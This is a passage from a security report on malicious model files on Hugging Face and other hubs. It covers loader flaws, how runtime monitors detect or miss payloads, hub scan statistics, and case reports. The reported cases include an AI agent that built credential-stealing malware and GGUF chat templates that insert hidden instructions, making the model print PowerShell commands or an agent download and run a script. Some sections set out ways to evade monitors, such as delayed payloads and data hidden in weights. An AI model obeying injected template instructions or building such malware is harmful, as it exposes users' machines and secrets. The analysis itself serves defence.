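A safeguard in Hugging Face's Transformers library also failed, as Keras's had. Pluto Security found a way around trust_remote_code, the setting that controls whether the library runs a publisher's own Python code. A model's settings file could fill in a value meant only for the library's internal use and point it to a second repository. The library then downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it as the model loaded, without warning the user. The model's weights could be harmless.

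NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version of the library before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and adds that the victim must have installed an optional package called kernels, which supplies fast code for graphics processors. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traces the flaw to a specific change to the library in August 2025.

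The optional kernels package also affects how many people were at risk. Users downloaded the vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times in the 187 days before the fix, but downloaded kernels only about 1.7 million times. The smaller number is the better guide to exposure, although both are counts of downloads, not machines.

Hugging Face released the fix in March 2026, within ten days of the first report. The CVE entry appeared 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention of a security problem in the release notes, with no indication of its severity. This left developers of static scanners with little to base a rule on, whereas a monitor based on behaviour does not require prior knowledge of the flaw.

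Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had similar problems. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, trace them to a gap between two steps. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but it loaded the code later. This could go wrong in several ways:

- Some ways of loading a model skipped the download step. As OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* explains, they skipped the check too.
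- The two steps used different rules to recognise custom code. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* states that version 0.37.0 could therefore run a repository's code without the user's permission.
- A publisher could change the repository between the check and the main download. The gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds, but a popular repository would give an attacker many chances.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also reported a related weakness in Transformers that lets a publisher replace code after the user has agreed to run it. Transformers prints a warning but still runs the new code.

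The ModelShield and RE-MOAT tests don't include these flaws, so the monitors' likely responses have to be inferred from their designs. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the downloaded code reads cloud credentials and a private key, then contacts an outside server. ModelShield has patterns for that sequence. The library's earlier download of the malicious code is harder to recognise because the code and the model both come from Hugging Face. If the user had already saved the model to disk, a rule like MOAT's, which permits no network use during loading, would flag the download. On a server that fetches models as it loads them, the same connection would look normal.

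### New routes to familiar effects

These tests are good evidence that encoding an attack in a new way does not hide an effect the monitor already recognises. RE-MOAT's result is the stronger evidence because its routes differ more and its lists came only from harmless models.

The perfect scores are much weaker evidence of how often the monitors would miss an attack in general. Even if RE-MOAT's 31 attacks had been a random sample, catching all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. But they were not a random sample, since they use ten routes to produce only four effects. Similarly, 25 of ModelShield's 29 attacks produce the same effect.

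Nobody in either test was trying to get past the monitor. Liu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in static scanners, and most of those they found, such as an incomplete denylist or an archive the tool can't open, don't apply to a tool that watches system calls. In an equivalent test of a monitor, skilled attackers would be given its rules and would try to do harm without triggering an alert. Ali and Case assume that attackers know the limits of existing scanners and try their files on them before publishing. Attackers could prepare for ModelShield in the same way, because its code and patterns are public.

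Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge that they built no defences against attackers who try to detect or evade this kind of analysis. They argue that this reflects present threats, because they know of no published model file that tries to do so, although other malware often does. That is a fair reason to use such a monitor for screening now, but a poor basis for predicting how well it will work once it is common, since attackers have had little reason to evade runtime analysis while model hubs rely mainly on static scanners.

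An attacker adapting to ModelShield would only need to find a harmful sequence that none of its 195 patterns describes. This would be harder with RE-MOAT, because its lists permit no network use and very few changes to files. Against RE-MOAT, the attacker would do better with a payload that stayed inactive until the analysis had ended.

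## Scans of public model hubs

Malicious files are far rarer on a public hub than in the PickleBall collection, so a hub scan is a harder test of false alarms. It also gives a rough idea of how many attacks there are to find.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) reports scans of Hugging Face models with a tracer called ModelTracer in later studies. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the static scanner MalHug, which ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. Digregorio and colleagues later scanned public models with RE-MOAT, and Ali and Case did so with ModelShield.

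| Tool | What it scanned | Method | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 12,973 model files | Python and system-call tracing during loading | 86 | 14 |
| MalHug | 705,991 repositories | Static analysis | Not reported | 91 |
| RE-MOAT | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | System-call tracing during loading | 23 | 23 |
| ModelShield, models uploaded March to May 2026 | 145,000 models | System-call tracing during loading and inference | Not reported | 41 |
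| ModelShield, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 more models | The same | Not reported | 105 |

The share confirmed as malicious ranges from about one in 930 for ModelTracer to one in 7,800 for MalHug. These figures don't show whether attacks are becoming more or less common, because the samples differ too much. MalHug's total includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them, while ModelShield looked only at recent uploads. Adding the papers' findings together would probably count some attacks twice, because nine of ModelTracer's 14 files contain almost the same code as a group of models that MalHug found.

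All 41 malicious models in ModelShield's first scan were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Ali and Case found none among the 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, two other hubs. At Hugging Face's rate, those 40,000 models would have included about 16 malicious ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How ModelTracer and MalHug worked

ModelTracer records from just before a model loads until just after. It uses Python's built-in tracing feature to list the functions that run. It also uses strace to list the system calls, because much of the loading code is not written in Python. Casey and colleagues then searched the records for calls that create or connect a socket, start a program or change a file's permissions. They also looked for *exec* and *eval*, Python functions that run text as code. One researcher read the flagged records, and a more senior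 colleague reviewed the conclusions.

MalHug checks models without running them. It lists the instructions in a pickle file and, if any look risky, translates the file back into readable code. It then applies taint analysis, which follows data through a program from a sensitive source to a place where it could do harm. For example, it can detect code that collects the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and passes them to a function that makes web requests. MalHug also uses text patterns to catch what taint analysis handles badly, such as shell commands.

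MalHug applies the same analysis to the Python code inside Keras Lambda layers. Fifteen of its 91 malicious models used such layers, and the other 76 used pickle or a related format. But when a TensorFlow model contains file operations, MalHug only marks it as potentially unsafe.

### Where the false alarms came from

Of the 86 files that ModelTracer flagged, 72 were harmless. In each of those 72 cases, the process had created a socket, bound it to the machine's own loopback address and closed it at once. An exception for loopback sockets would have removed all 72 false alarms. Nambiar et al. and Digregorio et al. each saw the same kind of mistake.

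Ali and Case write that 84% of the models flagged in this study were false positives. This is the share of alarms that were false (72 of 86), not the share of harmless models that caused an alarm. ModelTracer flagged 72 of 12,959 harmless files, a false-positive rate of only 0.56%. Most alarms were false despite this low rate because malicious files were rare.

The Python function *getattr*, which caused false alarms on the PickleBall collection, poses a problem for static scanners similar to the loopback problem. MalHug's first filter found *getattr* 3,775 times in model files, 95% of the suspicious items that Zhao and colleagues list for models. They examined how the files used it and found no malicious case.

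The software company JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false positives, many of them caused by *getattr*. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to stress other scanners' failings, but Zhao and colleagues' result supports its explanation. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It argues that so many warnings lead users to ignore the label.

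A scanner can also flag many models because it defines "unsafe" broadly. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the publisher's intention, so the flagged models are not all malware. If one model in 2,600 were malicious, as in ModelShield's first scan of Hugging Face, 1.41 million repositories would contain about 550 malicious models, or roughly 1% of the number Protect AI flagged.

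### Demonstrations and real malware

Only two of the first 41 models that ModelShield found are real malware, according to Ali and Case. Most of the others look like researchers' demonstrations. At least 31 have "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, in their names. Four accounts uploaded 22 of them, and 35 of the 41 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found them.

Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws, probably explain some of these uploads. In October 2024, Protect AI opened a bounty programme for flaws involving model files. By April 2025 it had received more than 200 reports, which it used to improve the scanner it runs on Hugging Face. A researcher who wants to prove that a file gets past that scanner has a reason to upload it there. This could also help explain why ModelShield found nothing on the other two hubs.

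The earlier scans also found demonstrations. Five of ModelTracer's 14 files only opened a web browser, listed a folder or printed a taunt. Zhao and colleagues classify some of MalHug's 91 models as researchers' experiments that posed no direct harm.

A file labeled "for research use" can still be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found ten models from one account that carried such warnings but still gave outside servers control of a shell. Anyone who missed the warning and loaded one would have been exposed.

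A demonstration with a working payload is a fair test of detection but is misleading for estimating risk. ModelShield's scan up to August 2026 found 105 more malicious models, and Ali and Case again describe two as real malware. This brings the total to four among about 329,000 Hugging Face models, or one in 82,000. The true rate is uncertain because there are only four cases, and the count excludes any malware that ModelShield missed, which is likely to be better hidden than the demonstrations.

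### Malicious models that the scans missed

A confirmed count includes only models that the tool flagged and a person then checked. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and Digregorio and colleagues confirmed all of them by hand. They did not check the other 77,951 files for missed attacks, so their result shows that the alarms were reliable but leaves the number of missed attacks unknown.

Casey and colleagues examined a random sample of 383 models by hand to check for malicious files that ModelTracer had missed. They found nothing malicious and concluded that ModelTracer had missed nothing, but the sample was too small to support that conclusion. Even if ModelTracer had missed all 14 of the malicious files it found, a random sample of 383 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. At 95% confidence, finding none is consistent with up to about 100 malicious files among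 those that ModelTracer passed.

Ali and Case used a more efficient check, running the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and examining by hand every model that at least one scanner flagged. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious and 557 were harmless. ModelShield had detected five of the eight.

Two of the three missed models crashed the framework before their payloads could run, but the payloads might still run on a machine with a different version of the framework. The third model read a sensitive file and did nothing harmful afterwards, so it matched none of ModelShield's attack patterns. Checking its actions against a list of expected ones, as MOAT does, would probably have caught it.

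Five out of eight is a detection rate of 63%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. If 63% were typical, the 105,000 Hugging Face models would have contained about 66 malicious ones, not 41. The check also depends on the static scanners, because an attack that both they and ModelShield missed would appear in neither count.

GPT-5.5 found one of the 41, the model that started *touch*, among 10,000 models that ModelShield had classed as harmless. ModelShield's own patterns therefore appear to have found only the other 40.

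Ali and Case also ran the static scanners on all 41 models:

| Tool | Detected, of 41 |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 |
| PickleScan | 23 |
| Fickling | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 38 |
| ModelShield | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score means little, because the list consists of models that Ali and Case had already credited it with detecting. The comparison also puts ModelScan and PickleScan at a disadvantage, because many of the uploaders were trying to evade such tools. Hugging Face's scanner had fully flagged only six of the 41 models and partly flagged one more.

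Ali and Case write that some of these models escaped every other scanner they tested, but their results by file format contradict this. Fickling caught all 19 models in plain pickle format and ModelAudit caught all 22 in other formats, so together they would have found every model on the list. However, both had raised many false alarms on the PickleBall collection.

### Why most alarms can be false

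The share of alarms that are real depends on the proportion of models that are malicious (p), the proportion of malicious models that the tool detects (S), and the proportion of harmless models that it flags (F).

share of alarms that are real = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

If exactly 41 of the 105,000 Hugging Face models in ModelShield's first scan were malicious, a tool that detected all 41 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,050 false alarms. Only 41 of its roughly 1,091 alarms, or 3.8%, would be real. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests described so far.

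| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | Static scanners combined, on 10,000 models | 5,850 | 0.7% |
| 1.2% | Highest rate consistent with ModelShield's test on 252 harmless files | 1,260 | 3% |
| 1% | Example | 1,050 | 3.8% |
| 0.56% | ModelTracer's scan | 580 | 7% |
| 0.1% | Example | 105 | 28% |
| 0.004% | Highest rate consistent with RE-MOAT's scan | 4 | 91% |

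For at least half the alarms to be real, the tool could wrongly flag at most about one in 2,600 harmless models. Showing this at 95% confidence would require a test on about 7,700 harmless files with no false alarms. The PickleBall collection is far too small for that. ModelShield had no false alarms on it, but a scan of 105,000 models could still produce anywhere from none to more than 1,000.

Ali and Case must have reviewed ModelShield's alarms from the hub scan to confirm 41 of them, but they do not report the total number of alarms. Without that total, readers cannot calculate ModelShield's false-positive rate on real uploads.

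RE-MOAT's result is much more informative. It raised no false alarms on 77,951 files, which puts an upper limit of about one in 26,000 on its false-positive rate. This limit assumes the files are independent, but many came from the same repositories. Counting repositories instead would roughly double the limit, but the rate would still be low enough for most alarms to be real.

However, Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 files from the scan, 12% of those they collected, because the models needed software packages that the test machine lacked. Models with unusual packages are more likely to do something outside the list of expected actions and so trigger false alarms. RE-MOAT raised no false alarms on models with extra packages in the PickleBall collection, but that test covered far fewer models.

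The calculation looks worse for someone who wants to find only real malware. Ali and Case count two of the 105,000 models as malware, so even RE-MOAT's four possible false alarms would outnumber them. Another 39 alarms would be about demonstrations. Those alarms would be correct, but someone would have to read each one to find the two about real malware.

### Models that the scans left out

The scans also excluded some files, which limits what they reveal about attacks. MalHug could not analyse about 55,000 models, 7% of those on the site, because their publishers had restricted access. RE-MOAT's scan left out files larger than 16 GiB, and ModelShield's left out those larger than 5 GB. ModelShield also stopped analysing any model that took longer than 300 seconds. These limits make the scans less representative of what AI nodes run, although they don't exclude every large model, because publishers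 often split a large language model into several files.

Ali and Case did not fully test every model they scanned. They could not build a separate software environment for each one, so they prepared five and chose the most suitable each time. These covered the frameworks that 99.8% of the models needed. But a payload that also required another package would have failed, and the model would have looked harmless. Five payloads failed for this reason when ModelShield first ran on the PickleBall collection.

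ModelTracer and RE-MOAT stopped monitoring once a model had loaded. Ali and Case list 19 of their 41 models as acting during inference, which suggests that a scan covering only loading could miss almost half of such attacks. The true share is probably lower, because the published system-call record for one of the 19, which opened a remote shell, shows the attack starting while the framework was still loading the model.

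Several kinds of attack were outside the scope of all four tools. None of them analysed GGUF files, for example, so their counts do not include malicious chat templates.

Scans also make malicious uploads look rarer than they were, because they miss models deleted before the scan. Hugging Face had removed 12 of the 41 models by September 2026, so a scan that began then would not have found them. RE-MOAT sampled repositories last updated in 2025, and it cannot have included any that the site had deleted before the researchers downloaded the sample.

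### From a hub to one company's machines

A hub scan counts every upload equally, but users mostly download a few popular models. Since 35 of the 41 malicious models had no downloads, a company that takes its models from well-known publishers should encounter malicious ones much less often than once in 2,600 models.

A company that screens models before use also has fewer false alarms to investigate than a hub does. Suppose it tests 200 new models a year. Even if malicious models were as common among them as on the hub, the company would expect to find one only about every 13 years. A tool with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about two false alarms a year at the company, compared with 1,000 at a hub that checks 100,000 uploads. Almost every alarm at the company would still be false, but a security team could easily investigate two a year. A tool that is too inaccurate for a hub may therefore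 be good enough for a company.

The rate of malicious files on the hub does not indicate the risk to a company that an attacker has targeted. Digregorio and colleagues point out that an attacker can send a model file directly to a victim, for example by email or through shared cloud storage. Such a file may never appear on a public hub, so hub scans would not count it.

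## Case reports of malware found in published models

Most of the malicious models found in hub scans were demonstrations. Reports on individual cases describe what attackers did when they apparently wanted access, passwords or money. Some give enough detail to work out what a monitor on the victim's machine would have recorded.

| Case | What the model posed as | What started the code | Where the harm began |
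|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI, early 2025 | Nothing in particular | Loading a pickle | The loading process |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | A small language model | Loading a pickle | A shell descended from the loading process |
| Mining campaign, September and October 2026 | Small Qwen2 models for testing | Loading with permission to run the publisher's Python code | The loading process |
| Credential stealer, November 2026 | Llama and Mistral language models | The same | The loading process |
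| Mir2k, November 2026 | "Uncensored" language models in GGUF format | The user running a command that the model printed | A separate shell |
| timdedid, November 2026 | "Uncensored" models for security work, also in GGUF | An AI agent obeying text that the chat template inserted | A shell started by the agent |

Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning about most of these models, but published cases overrepresent the scanners' misses because security companies have little reason to write about a file that the site has already flagged.

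### nullifAI: a payload in a broken file

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the technique behind them nullifAI. The models did not imitate a popular model, and the company thought they looked like a trial of a new method. They still carried a real payload, which adapted to the victim's operating system and opened a remote shell to a fixed internet address.

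The payload was at the start of the pickle, and the data after it was damaged. Python's loader executes each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the payload before stopping with an error. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, checked whether the file was valid before looking for dangerous functions.

ReversingLabs confirmed this by making a harmless pickle file that wrote text to disk. PickleScan flagged the intact file. When the company added one stray byte just before the end, PickleScan reported an error and no dangerous functions, but loading the file still wrote the text. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the company's report on 20 January and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

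ReversingLabs did not publish a system-call record, but the effects of a remote shell are well known. MOAT's list for PyTorch would flag the first socket, and ModelShield has patterns for the shell's other effects. The loading error would not hide these events from a monitor that runs in a separate process, but a tester who discards the record of any model that fails to load could miss them.

A sandbox test can also miss an attack if it doesn't open the file the way a victim would. The publisher had compressed both models with 7z, which PyTorch's ordinary loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. A sandbox that passed the downloaded file straight to that function would have recorded only an error.

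### The fake Qwen2 model

On 30 March 2026, ModelShield flagged a Hugging Face repository that posed as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory on the case, estimates that the 24-layer model described in the settings file would need about 300 MB of weights. The file that should have held them was only 10 KB and contained a pickle that opened a remote shell.

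The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The publisher had packed the pickle in TAR, an old archive format that PyTorch still opens but the scanners did not handle. Liu and colleagues had described this weakness in their study of scanners, but Ali and Case know of no earlier attack that used it.

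A comparison of the file's size with its settings would have exposed the fake without running anything. ModelShield has a size check, but it treats a file as a bare payload only if it is smaller than 1 KB, so this one was too large. The system-call record gave it away instead. Ali and Case's trace covers four processes:

1. Python opened the model file, unpacked the archive into a temporary folder and read the pickle. It also read the system's list of user accounts, which Ali and Case attribute to a routine lookup by a system library. After reading the last 110 bytes of the pickle, it started a child process.
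2. The child loaded standard system libraries and started another process.
3. That process ran bash, a common Linux shell. This matched a ModelShield pattern for malicious code execution.
4. The shell started a fourth process, which created a socket and tried to connect to the attacker's server. This matched a pattern for remote control.

A monitor that followed only the original Python process would have recorded some file activity and the creation of one child process, but ModelShield's tags connected all four.

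The trace ends with two error messages, 34 and 56 bytes long. Bash prints messages of these lengths when a server refuses the connection, so the attacker was probably not listening when ModelShield ran the model. ModelShield detected the attack from the connection attempt alone. Falco's rule for remote shells would probably not have raised an alert in this run, because it requires the process to copy a network connection onto its input or output, and the trace contains no such step.

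ModelShield labelled the Python process as loading but its descendant processes as inference, although they started while PyTorch was still loading the file. The wrong label did not prevent detection, but it is probably why Ali and Case list this attack under inference.

Ali and Case also told Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server. Hugging Face removed the model within two days, and Amazon took action against the server.

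### Other malware that ModelShield found

The other model that Ali and Case class as real malware in their first scan posed as a small add-on for adjusting an existing model. While loading, it started a shell, collected environment variables and details of the machine and its user, and sent them to four outside addresses over encrypted web connections. It had no recorded downloads. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but it was still online in September 2026, so flagging does not necessarily lead to removal.

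By 19 August, continued scanning had found two more malicious models. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small text model, and started shells while loading. ModelShield detected it within an hour of upload, when it already had 126 downloads. The other posed as a Llama model. It read the administrator's shell history, a file of previously typed commands that can include passwords, then collected details of the machine and opened a remote shell. ModelShield detected it three hours after upload, and Hugging Face disabled it after Ali and Case reported it.

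All four samples started a shell, which a runtime monitor can easily catch. A shell is convenient for running commands, but a payload can also steal data from inside the Python process without starting one.

### The credential stealer built by an AI agent

In November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign that relied mainly on Python code shipped with the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives an account of the findings. On 24 November, a new account on Hugging Face published what looked like a tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The repository contained a credential stealer in place of weights, with three ways for it to run:

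- The settings file directed the Transformers library to the attacker's Python files. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the library ran them before reading any weights.
- Two pickle files contained the same code. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks them.
- The chat template tried to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. Transformers blocks this, but some inference servers run templates without the restriction.

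The payload collected environment variables from its own process and from the first process in the container. It also took the container's access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, and listed processes, network routes and graphics processors. It uploaded the results as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token included in the code.

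The upload to Hugging Face was hard to detect by its destination. A server that fetches models connects there routinely, so a list of approved destinations would allow the upload. The connection is also encrypted, so a system-call monitor can record how much data the process sent, but not that the data became a file in someone's repository.

The reads before the upload are more revealing, because a model loader has no obvious reason to open another process's environment or a Kubernetes token. Checking against a list of expected actions, as MOAT does, would flag both. ModelShield's size comparison might be less reliable, because the payload combined data from several sources into one upload, so the upload's size need not match that of any single read. Neither monitor would directly record the theft of the process's own environment variables, because Python already holds a copy in memory.

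ThreatRoundup recommends the simpler defence of letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads at the proxy, the machine that relays their web traffic. This would stop the theft even if the monitor did not recognise it.

A test run of the malware exposed the campaign. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including a task list, a database password and a key for an AI service. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the malware came from ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on the language model GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

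Five hours later, the same account published a fake Mistral model that contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code searched for model folders and the settings of particular databases, which suggests that the attacker was targeting a specific model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

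### A mining campaign against GPU servers

Another campaign that used trust_remote_code targeted AI nodes. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's investigation. From September 2026, seven accounts published 31 repositories that posed as small Qwen2 models for testing. The intended victims ran the model-serving programs Xinference and GPUStack on GPU servers.

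The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a remote shell. Hugging Face's third-party scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, did not identify the Python code as malicious.

On a monitored server, the model loader would start an unfamiliar program that kept running after the loader finished and contacted a mining service. This behavior is much easier to detect than an upload to Hugging Face, and ModelShield has patterns for mining. A later version of the malware included a script for breaking out of the container and taking over the host. After a breakout, monitoring inside the container could not be relied on.

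Pluto Security found rare evidence of victims. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same time. The mining stopped after about six minutes. An administrator may have intervened, but Antipov does not say what might have alerted them.

Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts linked to the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When the report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

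### GGUF models with a hidden trojan

In the GGUF cases, loading the model does no harm. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. By the next day, the repositories had 2,428 downloads.

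Most of the malicious models from ModelShield's first scan were still online in September, so these five are not the only ones on the site. Malspark's figure is better read as a count of GGUF files that use a poisoned chat template or hidden data. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 was malicious in this way.

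Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each GGUF file contained a working model followed by a Windows trojan, a hidden program that gives an attacker control of the computer. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that list where each tensor, or array of weights, is stored. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio use this information to load the tensors and ignore anything after the last one. The trojan therefore did not affect how the model worked and could not start by itself.

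A static scanner can find such data by comparing the file's length with the end of the last tensor listed in its tables. If the last tensor ends at 5,600 MB in a 5,612 MB file, the remaining 12 MB are not part of the model. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, makes this comparison, checks the chat template and can rebuild the file without the extra data. The safetensors loader has a similar check and refuses any file whose tensors do not fill it exactly.

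Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attacker had put filler after one copy of the trojan and compressed the other, which made both harder to recognise. The files' size may also have helped them avoid detection. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to documentation cited in Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and many language models are larger.

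### How the chat template started the attack

Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates added a hidden instruction to every conversation, telling the model to begin each answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command shell. If the user copied that command into PowerShell and ran it, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

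The template only added text, as chat templates normally do, so it did not need to break out of its restricted environment or call the operating system. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, but Düzgün found no earlier report of an attack that combined such instructions with a program stored after the weights.

Once started, the trojan could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes. The trojan also marked its process as critical, so Windows would crash if someone ended it.

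Before doing any of this, the trojan looked for signs of a virtual machine or analysis tools. Digregorio and colleagues had known of no published model file that tried to detect analysis. The Mir2k models don't do so when they load, but the trojan hidden inside them does. An analyst who ran the extracted trojan in an ordinary sandbox might therefore see little of what it could do.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as a command shell. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

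### What a monitor would record in the GGUF cases

In both campaigns, the process that runs the model reads its weights and produces text, as it would for any other model. A system-call monitor might record that the process sent a few hundred bytes to the chat window, but it would not treat those bytes differently for containing a command.

The table shows what monitors with different coverage could record. Its entries are inferred from the published descriptions of the attacks, because nobody has published a system-call trace of them.

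| What the monitor covers | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| The model's process and its descendants | Normal activity | Normal activity, unless the agent is part of the same process tree |
| The whole machine, with the user or agent on it | PowerShell opens the model file, writes a program and starts it | The agent starts PowerShell, which downloads and runs a script |
| The whole model server, with the user or agent on another machine | Normal activity | Normal activity |

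When the user pastes the Mir2k command into PowerShell, the new process descends from the user's terminal, not from the model's process. A monitor tied to the loader, such as MOAT or ModelShield, would miss everything that follows. A monitor that covers the whole machine can record PowerShell writing a program file, the program starting, and the creation of the scheduled task. Ordinary Windows security software looks for such behaviour whether or not a model is involved.

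An investigator would need the record of PowerShell opening the GGUF file to trace the attack back to the model. Few programs other than model software should read such a file, and fewer still should write a program to disk straight afterwards, so a rule that detects this combination is promising. ThreatRoundup suggests that defenders watch for it and for agents that start hidden PowerShell downloads, but reports no test of how many false alarms these rules would cause.

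An agent attack is harder to judge because many agents are meant to run commands. A download followed by a script could also be a harmless installation. The monitor can record which program started the shell, but the reason is in the text that passed between the template, the model and the agent, so an investigator would also need the agent's logs.

The bottom row of the table matters most for companies that run models on shared servers. A server might send the poisoned answer to an agent on an employee's laptop, where the shell then starts. Even complete monitoring of the server would reveal nothing. The timdedid attack could work this way because the agent downloads its script from the internet. The Mir2k attack would fail unless the laptop also had a copy of the model file.

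Both attacks relied on PowerShell, and the recovered trojan runs only on Windows, so a typical Linux AI node was not at direct risk. However, template attacks in general do not depend on the operating system or the GGUF format. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

A sandbox test that examines the model's answers could catch the Mir2k template, because every answer would begin with a command. ModelShield would not detect the commands in these answers even if it supported GGUF, because its patterns apply only to system calls. A test would catch the timdedid template only if a question contained the right phrase.

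### Takedown status

Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories by 28 November. Faisal reports that their combined downloads had risen to 2,807 by then. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another service for distributing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed that the copy was malicious by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one Malspark had published.

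Removing a repository does not delete the file from computers that have already downloaded it. Companies may also have copies in internal model stores, sometimes under new names, so Cornelißen advises checking fingerprints as well as names.

People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November have the trojan on disk but not the later template that prompts them to start it. A scan on the day of the upload would have found a harmless template, but a check for extra data would have found the trojan. A company that approves a model therefore needs to keep that exact version and check each update.

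### Downloads and infections

Download counts are a poor measure of how many machines an attack reached. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but according to the article, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a file several times. In these attacks, the user or an agent also had to run a command. Nobody has reported how many machines were infected.

Automated systems may account for many downloads. The fake MiniLM model was downloaded 126 times within an hour of upload, which seems high for human users of an unknown model. Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a repository look popular. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports more than 200,000 recorded downloads in a day for a fake copy of an OpenAI release. HiddenLayer thought the count was probably inflated, but it helped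 put the malware on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories.

Of these cases, only the mining campaign has a count of machines seen running the payload. Researchers observed nine, while the campaign's most popular repository had 28,412 downloads. The true number of victims could be much higher, because the researchers could not see every server, but the download count is not a reliable basis for estimating it.

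Case reports also cover only the attacks that someone discovered, and the known cases suggest that discovery depends partly on luck. JFrog learned about the AI agent from secrets the agent had leaked about itself. Pluto Security found the first wave of mining repositories through backup files the attacker had left in a test account. More careful attackers would leave fewer clues, so their methods are probably under-represented in published reports.

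Almost all of these discoveries came from people examining what was on the hub. None of the reports describes a victim whose own monitoring caught a malicious model, though such monitoring could explain why the nine machines stopped mining. Companies often keep such incidents private, so the public cases can't show how often monitoring works in practice.

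## Laboratory payloads that produce no suspicious system activity

A system-call monitor can detect a payload only if the payload makes unusual system calls. In the GGUF campaigns of November 2026, the process that ran the model made none, and researchers have demonstrated other payloads that leave little or nothing for a monitor to record. Some of these only delay the suspicious action. Others cause harm through the model's answers, so they don't need to attack the machine.

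### Data hidden in the weights

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, eight set the rough size and the other 23 fix the exact value. Changing the lowest eight of those 23 bits alters a weight by at most about 0.003%, yet they can hold a byte of unrelated data. A model with 100 million weights could therefore carry 100 MB.

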